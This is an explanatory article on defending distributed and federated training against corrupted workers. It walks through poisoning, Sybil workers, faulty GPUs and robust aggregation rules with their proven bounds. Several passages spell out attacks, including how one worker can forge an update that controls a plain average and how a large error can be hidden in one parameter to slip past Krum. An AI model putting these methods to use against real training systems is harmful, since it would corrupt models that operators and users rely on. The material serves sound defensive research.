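If the shards are random, honest updates should lie about √(dσ²/b) from a common centre. A vector many times further away is unlikely to have come from a random minibatch. In the data set with three kinds of examples, honest updates with minibatches of 100 are typically 0.35 from the full gradient. A forged update of (10, 10) would be about 18 away, more than 50 times as far. The server can detect such an update without any training data if enough of the other updates are honest. Many aggregation rules designed to resist corrupted workers use this clustering.

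Honest updates still vary, so a corrupted worker can choose a harmful vector within their normal spread. This spread grows with the number of parameters d, because the expected squared distance of an honest update from the full gradient is dσ²/b. Suppose a network has 100 million parameters, and the standard deviation of an honest update is 0.001 for each one. The typical distance from the full gradient is then √(100,000,000 × 0.001²) = 10. A corrupted update could match the full gradient everywhere except in one parameter, where it is off by 10, or 10,000 standard deviations, and still be no further away than a typical honest update.

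An update's similarity to the others does not prove that the worker used its assigned shard. When shards are random, any other random sample from the same data set would produce updates with almost the same distribution. A worker could ignore its assigned images and compute gradients from 1,200 other randomly chosen ones without leaving an obvious sign in its updates.

Clustering also fails to expose data that an attacker tampered with before the split. If 600 of the 60,000 images are poisoned, each of the 50 workers receives about 12. Every worker then sends a slightly poisoned update, so none stands out.

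### When shards differ

Heterogeneity is the part of the honest spread that comes from differences between the workers' data. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a common measure, called gradient dissimilarity:

(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵣ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖², summed over the workers r in H.

Here ∇Lᵣ is the gradient over worker r's entire shard, and ∇L_H is the average of these gradients over the uncorrupted workers. Because each gradient covers a whole shard, the heterogeneity measure contains no minibatch noise. The spread of honest updates is roughly the heterogeneity plus the within-shard variance divided by the minibatch size b, so larger minibatches reduce only the second term.

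If each worker has 1,000 examples chosen at random from the data set with three kinds of examples, the expected heterogeneity is about 12.4/1,000, or 0.012. If the operator instead gives each worker only one kind, with a third of the workers assigned to each kind, the heterogeneity is 12.4, a thousand times as large. Increasing the minibatch size will not reduce it.

*BOBA* (2022) describes the geometry when workers differ only in how common each class is in their data. If pᵣ꜀ is the share of class c in worker r's shard and ∇L꜀ is the average gradient for that class, then

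∇Lᵣ(θ) = Σ pᵣ꜀ · ∇L꜀(θ), summed over the classes c.

When data from ten equal classes is split at random, each class makes up about 0.1 of every worker's shard, so the workers' gradients are centred on nearly the same point. If each worker has only one class, honest updates form separate groups, one for each class, and the only worker with a rare class may look like an outlier.

In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of handwritten digits with ten workers, one of which had false labels. They measured heterogeneity as the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient. This distance was smallest when the data were split randomly, larger when the workers had different mixtures of digits, and largest when each worker had a single digit. In the last case,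 the most distant honest worker was about as far from the average as the worker with false labels, so the server could not have used distance alone to decide which of them to exclude.

Mathematical guarantees therefore need a limit on heterogeneity. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) assumes that two constants, G and B, exist such that the heterogeneity is at most

G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖²

for all values of θ. The second term allows shards to differ more where the average gradient is large. The paper points out that without some bound of this sort, no meaningful guarantee is possible.

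Differences between workers' data can harm a defence against poisoned updates more than they harm ordinary training. Douillard and colleagues divided web text into clusters of similar documents and gave one cluster to each worker. The workers' pseudo-gradients were less alike than with random shards, and less alike with eight clusters than with four. With eight workers, the final perplexity was 15.02 for clustered shards and 15.08 for random ones. Averaging therefore worked about equally well in both cases, but a server looking for outliers would have had more difficulty with the clustered shards.

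Hospitals can differ in more than how often each diagnosis occurs. Avent and colleagues list several kinds of difference between workers. The inputs may vary, as handwriting does between people who write the same words. Examples with the same label may look different, as parked cars do in snowy and warm places. People may disagree about how to label the same input, and some workers may have far more data than others. Most experiments imitate only differences in class frequency, by splitting a standard data set by label. Avent and colleagues called the way real shards differ an important open question.

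### Who controls the assignment

The table draws on Avent and colleagues' comparison of data centres with the two main forms of federated learning.

| Setting | Who determines the shards | Can the operator reshuffle the data? | Typical number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The operator, who can let any worker read any part of the data | Yes | 1 to 1,000 |
| Hospitals and other organisations | Each organisation, through the records it collects | No | 2 to 100 |
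| Phones | Each user, through what they do on the phone | No | Up to 10 billion |

When the workers are phones, the mix of data can change during the day. Phones typically take part at night, when they are idle and charging, so the time of a round affects which regions the updates come from.

A data-centre operator can keep heterogeneity low by reshuffling data among workers, and can check a suspicious update by giving the same shard to another worker. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Distributed Learning Against Both Distributional Shifts and Byzantine Attacks* that neither is possible in federated learning, because users' privacy prevents the operator from copying or reassigning their data. Workers are therefore harder to compare when they are phones or institutions whose data the operator cannot inspect than when they are machines a company already trusts.

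When a language model is trained over the internet on public text, the operator can assign random shards of that text to machines that belong to strangers. Honest updates then have a common centre, as they would in a data centre, but the operator cannot directly control what each machine does with its shard.

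## What one corrupted worker can reach

A corrupted worker can change the model without breaking into the server, because in every round the server sends it the current parameters and accepts an update vector in return. How much harm the worker can do depends on where the attacker interferes, how the server combines the updates, and what the attacker knows about the other workers.

### From the shard to the server

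The table follows the data from the shard to the shared parameters.

| Point of attack | What an attacker can change | What the server might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shard | The examples or labels a worker trains on | An unusual update, or the false data itself if the operator can read the shard |
| Local computation | The entire update | A wrong format, or an unusual length or direction |
| Message in transit | The update, or the parameters on their way to the worker | A signature that does not match the message |
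| Worker identity | The number of workers one party controls | Shared network addresses, near-identical updates or failed device checks |
| Server | The parameters themselves | Nothing reliable, because the attacker controls the checks too |

An attacker may control all of a worker's data or only some of it. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) treats these as separate cases. A phone's owner can fill its whole shard with false text, while someone who publishes false text on the web can usually reach only a fraction of any shard.

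An attacker who controls the worker's software has much more freedom. Chen and colleagues note that outsiders can easily reprogram the devices that owners lend to federated learning. A reprogrammed worker can send any update in the right format. It gains little by sending nothing, because in the model of Blanchard and colleagues the server counts a missing update as a vector of zeros.

An attacker who controls a worker's software also knows the model, because a worker needs the parameters to compute a gradient (though in sparse advertising models it may receive only the ones it needs). The attacker can therefore test a forged update on a private copy of the model before sending it.

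*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that an intruder between a worker and the server could alter their messages. A digital signature would expose the change, because the intruder lacks the worker's secret key. But a signature proves only who sent an update, so a corrupted worker can still sign a forged one.

One attacker can also register many workers, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) explain in *XFED* that emulators and virtual machines make fake workers fairly cheap to run, although systems that verify devices may detect them. If 30 honest people each run one worker and an attacker registers ten, the attacker controls a quarter of the updates. All ten count toward the limit f in mathematical guarantees, even though one attacker controls them.

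An attacker who controls the server can ignore the updates and write any parameters. If the parameters are split across several servers, the attacker controls the portion on each compromised server. Blanchard and colleagues suggest guarding against this by running copies of the server on several machines.

### One worker against an average

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine worker can dictate the result of any aggregation rule that only adds up the updates with fixed weights. Such a rule has the form

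F(g₁, …, gₙ) = λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ,

where none of the weights λ is zero. For the plain average, every weight is 1/n.

The proof is short. Let worker n be corrupted, and let U be the vector it wants the server to use. It sends

gₙ = (1/λₙ) · (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁).

The server multiplies this vector by λₙ, which gives U minus the weighted sum of the honest updates. It then adds that weighted sum, so the honest updates cancel and the result is exactly U.

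Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, and nine honest workers each send 1. An attacker who controls the tenth wants the average to be −1, so the attacker sends 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The average is (9 − 19)/10 = −1, and the server moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Adding honest workers does not prevent this, because with 999 of them the attacker would send −1,999 to get the same average.

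Unequal weights don't help either, unless the server gives the corrupted worker a weight of zero, which requires knowing which worker is corrupted. Chen and colleagues also consider averaging a random subset of the updates, but this fails in their model because the attacker knows the server's random choices in advance. In practice an attacker might not know them, but its worker would still be in some of the subsets.

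*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) reviewed federated learning and reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule used in production. The result therefore applied to real systems at the time.

### Limiting the length of each update

The proof needs updates of unlimited length, because the vector the attacker must send grows with the number of workers. Number formats have a maximum value, but in bfloat16, a common training format, it is about 3 × 10³⁸.

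The server can set a much lower limit by norm clipping. The norm of an update, ‖g‖, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server chooses a cap M and replaces each update g with

g / max(1, ‖g‖/M).

Clipping shortens any update longer than a limit M to length M without changing its direction. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) assumes that the attacker knows M and always keeps its updates within that limit. Against such an attacker, discarding overlong updates works no better than shortening them.

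With a cap of 2, the server shortens −19 to −2. The average becomes (9 − 2)/10 = 0.7, so the parameter moves in the right direction, but less than it should. Each worker can now contribute at most M/n to the average, so f corrupted workers can contribute at most fM/n. They can shift the average by up to twice that amount from what it would have been had they been honest, because their corrupted updates also replace their honest ones.

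The cap has to be high enough for honest updates, which may be mostly noise. In the earlier language-model example with eight workers, a typical honest update is about 2.9 times as long as the full gradient. Suppose the server sets the cap at that length, and the corrupted workers know the gradient's direction and push against it. One corrupted worker would remove 0.37 gradient lengths from the average, while the seven honest workers together would contribute 0.875. Two corrupted workers would almost cancel the honest contribution, and three would reverse the direction of the average.

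Clipping also limits only how far a worker can move the parameter in one round, not the total over many rounds. In the example with ten workers, if the tenth sends −2 every round and the learning rate is 0.05, its contribution raises the parameter by 0.01 per round. The total change depends on the honest workers' data. If their gradient is 2(w − 3), it grows as w moves away from 3, and the parameter settles at about 3.11. If the parameter has no effect on their loss, their gradients for it are zero, and it moves by 10 after 1,000 rounds.

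A backdoor can exploit this second case because honest data seldom contain its trigger. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies backdoors by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. Clipping and outlier detection work best when the distance is large. When it is small, a server can often remove the backdoor by training the model further on a little clean data. As the distance grows, it becomes harder to do this without damaging the model. An attacker can choose a distance that the server's defence does not cover.

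Fenaux and colleagues tested 13 defences that relied on one of these approaches or combined them poorly. They broke all 13 with at most four malicious workers out of 20, and some with only one. Their three best combinations of the two approaches withstood every attack they tried. Those combinations require the server to have its own clean data (2,000 images in one test), and an operator of private training may not have any. One worker in 20 is a much larger share of the workers than an attacker with a few phones would control.

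### What attackers want

An attacker who only wants to stop training can send updates that make the loss explode. The operator would soon notice and could restart from an earlier copy of the model, but the attacker could then do it again.

An attacker can lower accuracy less conspicuously by keeping the loss from rising suddenly. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks that lower accuracy especially relevant to deployed systems because they can affect many users and go undetected for a long time. They also point out that a server cannot distinguish such an attack from an arbitrary malfunction by looking at the updates.

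An attacker who plants a backdoor must preserve the model's ordinary accuracy, or the operator may never release the model. With a trigger like the BadNets patch, the attacker must alter each input. The trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally, such as green paint on a car, in which case the model may misclassify other people's photographs without further action by the attacker.

### What attackers know

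At one extreme, the attacker controls a single device and cannot communicate with any other. Mouri and colleagues assume that this attacker knows only the device's data, its training program, and the models the server has sent it. At the other extreme, Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker read every honest update in a round before sending its own. Several corrupted workers that share their data fall between the two.

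Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge the objection that defending against an omniscient worker might be wasteful, since no real worker is omniscient. They prove that, for a broad class of problems, protection against Byzantine workers is also optimal against poisoned data. Fenaux and colleagues defend the assumption of omniscience by analogy with cryptography, where designers also plan for the strongest attacker.

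Attacking a plain average takes far less knowledge than the proof assumes. Suppose the attacker can only guess the average of the honest updates. Let ĝ be the guess and ḡ the true average. If one corrupted worker sends nU − (n − 1)ĝ, the result is

F = U + ((n − 1)/n) · (ḡ − ĝ).

The attacker misses its target by slightly less than the error in its guess of the honest workers' average. If the nine honest workers send an average of 1.2 and the attacker assumes 1, its update of −19 brings the overall average to −0.82 instead of −1.

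A worker has two ways to make such a guess. With random shards, it can compute its own honest gradient, which estimates the same vector as everyone else's. It can also compare the parameters from two successive rounds. If the server takes plain gradient steps with a known learning rate γ, the last aggregate was (θ(t) − θ(t+1))/γ. The worker can then subtract its own share to get the average of the other workers' updates, one round late.

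To get past a more selective rule, such as a median, an attacker needs better estimates of how honest updates vary. An attacker who can see the model or the honest updates may be able to match those updates' typical size and variation, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*. But Mouri and colleagues lowered accuracy under eight defences with workers that could not communicate and did not know which rule the server used, so hiding honest updates from the attacker is weak protection.

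### Chips that silently compute wrong values

In a data centre, a corrupted worker may simply have a defective chip. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware computes a wrong value without raising an error. According to Meta (2025), silicon defects often cause it, and it can go unnoticed for a long time unless the results are far off.

A faulty chip can produce values as extreme as an attacker's. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one calculation on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. A single infinite entry in one worker's update makes the same entry of the average infinite or undefined, however many honest workers contribute. Norm clipping cannot repair it, because infinity divided by infinity is undefined.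 The server has to reject such updates separately.

Less extreme errors may look like ordinary numerical noise. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that faults could also cause brief spikes in the loss or permanently change the course of training. In their tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest step after a suspicious update worked effectively as a remedy.

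*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption, and that Google estimated such corruption occurred every week or two in its large training runs. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company repeated about 0.25% of training steps on suspicion of corruption. Hardware was at fault in 6% of those cases, or about one in 6,700 of all training steps.

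The most detailed figures come from ByteDance in July 2026. Lei and colleagues monitored 35 million GPU-hours of language-model training and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job with 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counts based on interrupted jobs, such as Meta's, probably miss most incidents. The true number may be higher than 18, because the monitoring checked only some of the calculations. The rate fell as engineers removed faulty GPUs, with 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second.

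Testing chips before use is not enough. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that standard stress tests missed over 60% of defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults appeared before deployment, while 40% appeared about a year after it. When engineers repeated the calculation that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved model, and six had sudden jumps in the loss, at different steps.

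A faulty chip has no goal and does not coordinate with other chips, so it poses less danger than the Byzantine model assumes. It also tends to fail repeatedly, which helps the operator find it. Lei and colleagues traced all their incidents to persistent faults in computation or memory, and none to communication, where several layers of error checking protect the data. Their system also issues a warning when one worker's numerical discrepancy is far larger than the rest. Eleven of its 21 warnings came from GPUs with faults that the engineers could reproduce.

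### Where each threat is realistic

Deliberate attacks are harder to carry out in a data centre than on volunteers' devices. Chen and colleagues note that operators protect data centres through system architecture, hardware and monitoring. An intruder or a dishonest employee could still corrupt a worker, but might find it more useful to tamper with the server or the training data.

When the workers are phones, the main question is how many an attacker could control. Published attacks often assume control of up to 25% of participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues calculate that for Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. They consider two threats realistic. In one, the attacker poisons data in advance without seeing the model. In the other, the attacker takes full control of a small number of devices, follows the model as it changes, and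 forges their updates.

In one set of experiments, forged updates from 0.01% of participants reduced the accuracy of a handwriting model trained with plain averaging from 83.4% to 73.4%. With aggregation rules designed to resist corruption, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point, even when 1% of participants were compromised. Norm clipping protected the model as well as more complicated rules did.

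Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that these results contradict earlier claims that one compromised participant prevents plain averaging from working. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues still holds, but it assumes that a corrupted worker takes part in the round. If 0.01% of phones are compromised, a random selection of 6,500 will contain none of them about half the time, and rounds without compromised phones can repair some of the damage. The experiments measured overall accuracy, so they do not show that clipping stops backdoors.

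Malware could make large attacks on phones more practical. Mouri and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that infects phones, detects when they take part in training and alters their updates using only local information. The attacker would not need to coordinate the phones, but Mouri and colleagues estimate that the malware would usually have to infect about 20% of them, or 200,000 in a system of a million.

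Hospitals and banks join federated projects under contract and have professionals to maintain their software, so Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates unlikely there. But these projects have few participants. In the radiotherapy project between Heidelberg and Utrecht, one compromised client would have been half of the workers, which is too many for any general guarantee.

Training that anyone can join comes closest to the Byzantine model. An attacker can join without breaking into anyone's machine, run any software, and add workers for as long as it is willing to obtain more identities. If the workers exchange full updates in an all-gather, an attacker that can hold back its own update until it has the others could calculate exactly what to send to control a plain average.

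## Aggregation rules that limit corrupted updates

A server can protect against forged updates by replacing the plain average with a robust aggregation rule, which gives extreme vectors little or no influence. Several of these rules come from statistics, where the same problem arises whenever some measurements in a sample are wrong.

A small example can illustrate all of these rules. Seven workers train a model with one parameter. Five are honest and send updates of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. The other two are corrupted, and each sends −10. The plain average of all seven updates is −2.13, so the server would move the parameter in the wrong direction. A robust rule should return a value close to 1.02 without knowing which workers are corrupted.

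### The median and the trimmed mean

The median is the middle value of a sorted list, which is 0.9 for the list here: −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4. It would still be 0.9 if the attackers sent −1,000,000 instead of −10. As long as fewer than half of the values are forged, at least one honest value lies at or below the median and at least one lies at or above it, so attackers cannot push the median outside the range of honest values.

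An update has d entries, and the coordinate-wise median treats each one separately. Entry k of the result is

Fₖ = median(g₁ₖ, g₂ₖ, …, gₙₖ).

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. The server sorts the n values, drops the f smallest and the f largest, and averages the rest. If g₍ⱼ₎ₖ is the j-th smallest value for parameter k, then

Fₖ = (1/(n − 2f)) · Σ g₍ⱼ₎ₖ, summed from j = f + 1 to n − f.

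With f = 2, the server drops both forged values and the honest 1.1 and 1.4, because either end of the list could be corrupted. The remaining values, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, average 0.87.

The median and the trimmed mean both tolerate any number of corrupted workers below half. They also require little compute. Computing the median takes time proportional to dn, and the trimmed mean needs about dn·log n if the server sorts the values.

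*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses how much accuracy the two rules lose when shards are random. If each worker has s examples, the error of a model trained with the trimmed mean is proportional to

f/(n√s) + 1/√(ns),

apart from logarithmic factors. The second term would remain even if every worker were honest, and the first is the price of corruption. With 50 workers, ten of them corrupted, and 1,200 examples each, the terms are 0.0058 and 0.0041. The median adds a third term, 1/s, which is 0.0008 here, but its guarantee needs weaker assumptions about how the gradients vary.

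Treating each parameter separately can produce a vector unlike any the workers sent. Suppose three honest workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but their coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing. This would be a serious problem for the sparse advertising models described earlier. Workers without a rare phrase in their data send zero for its parameter, so if more than half of the workers lack the phrase, the median is zero in every round.

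### The geometric median

The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a single point in d-dimensional space. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates:

F = the vector y that minimises Σ ‖y − gᵢ‖.

For the three sparse updates, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average.

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the updates, while the plain average minimises the sum of squared distances. Squaring makes the average fragile. Each update in effect pulls the result toward itself, and with squared distances the pull grows with distance, so one very distant vector can outweigh all the others. With plain distances, every update pulls equally hard. In one dimension, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 0.9 in the example. Three values pull it down and three pull it up, and the size of the forged values makes no difference.

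The geometric median also tolerates any f below n/2. It has no general closed-form formula, so the server approximates it iteratively. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) puts the amount of computation at about dn + d/ε² for a precision of ε.

### Krum

The server could pick the most central of the updates it received instead of calculating a new vector. Blanchard and colleagues first consider choosing the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one corrupted worker but fails against two that cooperate. One sends a distant value to shift the average, and the other sends the shifted average itself. In the example, one attacker could send −1,000 and the other −165.8, the resulting average of all seven values, and the server would choose −165.8.

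In a majority approach, the server examines every group of n − f updates, where n is the number of workers and f is the number that may be corrupted, and uses the most compact group. With seven workers and f = 2, there are only 21 groups, and the most compact one contains the five honest updates if the corrupted ones lie far from them. With 50 workers and f = 10, the server would have to compare about ten billion groups in every round.

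Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues named after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, combines the two ideas at a lower cost. Each update gets a score based only on its nearest neighbours:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to gᵢ.

The server then uses the update with the lowest score. In the example, each update has 7 − 2 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

| Update | Three nearest neighbours | Score |
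|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.7, 1.1 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.50 |
| −10 (both) | −10, 0.7, 0.9 | 233.3 |

Krum chooses 0.9. The distance between the two forged updates is zero, but each one's score also includes its distances to two more neighbours, which have to be honest. The original guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, so seven workers are the minimum for f = 2.

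To compute the scores, the server needs the distance between every pair of updates, so the amount of computation grows with dn². With 50 workers, there are 1,225 distances. For a model with a billion parameters, the server would compute about 1.2 trillion squared differences per round, compared with 50 billion additions for a plain average.

Krum's main weakness is that it uses one update and discards the rest, so the server can't average out the workers' minibatch noise. With 50 honest workers, a single update has 50 times the variance of their average.

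### MultiKrum

MultiKrum computes the same scores but averages the m updates with the lowest ones:

F = (1/m) · Σ gᵢ, summed over the m updates with the lowest scores.

Krum is the case m = 1. In the example, if the server keeps five updates, it keeps exactly the honest ones and gets their average, 1.02. If it keeps three, it averages 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and gets 1.0.

Blanchard and colleagues first proposed running Krum m times, removing the chosen update after each run. They mentioned the faster version, which computes the scores once, but did not prove its resilience.

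Krum and MultiKrum score an update by its total distance from the others, so an attacker can hide one large error in an otherwise accurate update. In the earlier example of a network with 100 million parameters, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 200. If a corrupted worker sends the full gradient with one parameter changed by 9, the squared distance between this forged update and an honest one is about 100 + 81 = 181, so Krum would rank the forged update higher.

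### Bulyan

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that convergence alone is not enough in high dimensions and proposes Bulyan, which combines distance-based selection with a check on each parameter.

1. The server applies Krum repeatedly, each time moving the chosen update to a list, until the list contains n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, the server finds the median of the listed values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

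If the forged update in the large network reaches the list, the second step removes its one extreme entry, because the honest values for that parameter lie close together.

However, Bulyan tolerates much less corruption. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so fewer than a quarter of the workers may be corrupted. In the example, f = 2, so Bulyan would need at least 11 workers, but there are only seven. With seven, the first step would list only three updates, and the second would have to discard four. Seven workers are enough only for f = 1, when the server lists five updates and averages three values per parameter.

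Running Krum from scratch n − 2f times would be slow, so Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2019), in *AGGREGATHOR*, compute the distances once and then update the scores, which keeps the computation proportional to dn². El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, propose a variant, multi-Bulyan. They prove that it slows learning only by a factor of (n − f)/n compared with plain averaging, so it approaches the speed of averaging when almost all workers are honest.

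| Rule | Result in the example | Workers needed to tolerate f | Computing cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.13 | Tolerates none | dn |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 2f + 1 | dn |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 2f + 1 | dn·log n |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 2f + 1 | dn + d/ε² |
| Krum | 0.9 | 2f + 3 | dn² |
| MultiKrum, five kept | 1.02 | 2f + 3 | dn² |
| Bulyan | Not possible with n = 7 | 4f + 3 | dn² |

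MultiKrum comes closest to the honest average here, but only because the forged values are so far from the honest ones. A different attack could reverse the ranking, so a fair comparison needs a measure that covers every possible attack.

### The robustness coefficient

Allouah and colleagues introduced such a measure in 2023, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, refined it. The robustness coefficient κ of a rule F is the largest possible value of

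‖F(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ_S‖² / ((1/|S|) · Σ ‖gᵢ − ḡ_S‖²), with the sum over the workers i in S.

S is any set of n − f workers that might be the honest ones, and ḡ_S is the average of their updates. The numerator is the squared error of the rule, and the denominator is the spread of the honest updates. Finding κ requires considering every possible list of updates and every choice of S. If κ is small, attackers can never push the result far from the honest average, relative to how much the honest workers' updates differ.

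In the example, the honest spread is 0.054. The median differs from the honest average by 0.12, so its ratio is 0.12²/0.054, or about 0.27. The ratio is 0.44 for the trimmed mean and 185 for the plain average. The plain average's coefficient is infinite because attackers could make its ratio arbitrarily large by forging larger values.

MultiKrum's ratio is zero in this case, but its coefficient is not, because the server cannot tell which five of the seven workers are honest. The honest workers could instead be those that sent −10, −10, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average would then be −3.48 and their spread 28.3, giving MultiKrum's output of 1.02 a ratio of 0.71.

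This uncertainty limits every rule. Allouah and colleagues prove that κ is always at least f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and the other f send 1. If all the honest workers sent 0, their spread is zero, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly 0. But the f workers who sent 1 might be honest, together with n − 2f of those who sent 0. The honest average is then f/(n − f), and the spread is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)². The rule still returns 0, because it receives the same numbers, and the ratio is

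(f/(n − f))² / (f(n − 2f)/(n − f)²) = f/(n − 2f).

For seven workers with f = 2, this is 0.67.

The same argument proves the earlier limit, that a rule can tolerate corruption only in fewer than half the workers. If half send 0 and half send 1, a rule with a finite coefficient would have to return 0 if the workers sending 0 are honest and 1 if the workers sending 1 are honest, but it receives identical updates in both cases. An estimate's breakdown point is the fraction of bad values at which it can become arbitrarily wrong. It is effectively zero for the plain average, since one bad value is enough, and one half for both medians, which is the highest possible.

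Performance gets worse well before half the workers are corrupted. With 50 workers, the lower bound f/(n − 2f) is 0.33 when 10 are corrupted, 2 when 20 are, and 12 when 24 are.

### New bounds for MultiKrum

Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum to Krum. In 2019, Damaskinos and colleagues published a proof that MultiKrum satisfies a robustness criterion concerning the expected direction of the aggregated update, for values of m up to n − f − 2. Bareilles and colleagues derived the first proven bound on MultiKrum's robustness coefficient in 2026. They describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, which is true for the coefficient but not for the older criterion.

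Bareilles and colleagues allow the server to keep up to n − f updates. When it keeps that many, they prove that

κ ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · (√((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f))².

If n > 3f also holds, then κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f). For Krum, the previous upper bound, 6(n − f)/(n − 2f), drops by about 3%, with (√2 + 1)², or about 5.83, replacing the factor 6.

The table evaluates these bounds and those of Allouah and colleagues for 50 workers, ten of them corrupted.

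| Rule | κ is at least | κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.33 | No general limit |
| Trimmed mean | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 1.5 | 7.77 |
| MultiKrum, 40 kept | 1.33 | 4.43 |

MultiKrum's coefficient has a smaller upper bound than Krum's, but the ranges of possible values overlap, so the coefficient itself may not be smaller. The trimmed mean has a stronger guarantee than MultiKrum in this case.

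The lower bound for MultiKrum comes from an attack in which ten honest workers send −1 and 30 send 0, so the honest average is −0.25. Ten corrupted workers send a value just below 1, which makes them slightly more central than the honest workers at −1. MultiKrum drops those honest workers and keeps the corrupted ones, and the result is about +0.25. The squared error is 0.25 and the variance of the honest values is 0.1875, so the lower bound is their ratio, 1.33.

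The medians have a different weakness, in that their coefficient does not approach zero as corruption becomes rare. Suppose 20 honest workers send −1, 20 send 1, and the ten corrupted workers also send 1. The honest average is 0 but the median is 1, so the ratio is 1. A single corrupted worker could shift the median just as far. The trimmed mean's coefficient does approach zero, and is at most 0.13 with one corrupted worker among 50.

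MultiKrum's exact coefficient is still unknown. With one corrupted worker among 50, it lies between 0.08 and 1.5. The upper bound is clearly too pessimistic when few workers are corrupted. For f = 0 the formula gives 1, although MultiKrum would then keep all the updates and return their exact average, with no error. The bound also depends on how many updates the server keeps. With 50 workers and f = 10, MultiKrum's upper bound is lower than Krum's only if the server keeps at least 25 updates.

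Papers use two versions of Krum, which can confuse comparisons. Allouah et al. and Bareilles et al. count one more neighbour than the original and prove their bounds for any f below n/2. In the running example, their version chooses 1.0 instead of 0.9, while MultiKrum with five updates gives 1.02 with either version.

These bounds omit d because the coefficient compares the error with the honest spread, which itself grows with d. They are therefore compatible with the finding in *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) that the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean depends on d in a way that is not optimal. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) instead compares the error with the variance in the one direction where honest updates vary most. By that measure, and without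 further assumptions about the gradients, the error of coordinate-wise rules is about √d times that of the best possible rule, or about 1,000 times for a million parameters. Allouah and colleagues point out that spectral methods, which analyse the directions in which updates vary, take more than linear time in d.

### What convergence guarantees promise

A bound on κ limits the error in one round. Allouah and colleagues turn it into a guarantee for a whole training run in which every honest worker computes the gradient over its entire shard. Let θ̂ be the parameters from the round in which the aggregated vector was shortest. After T rounds with a suitable learning rate,

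‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4K · (L_H(θ₀) − L*)/T.

Here L_H is the average loss of the honest workers, θ₀ is the starting point, L* is the lowest possible loss, and K is an upper limit on how quickly the gradients can change. G² is an upper limit on the heterogeneity between honest shards. The last term shrinks as training continues, but 4κG² remains.

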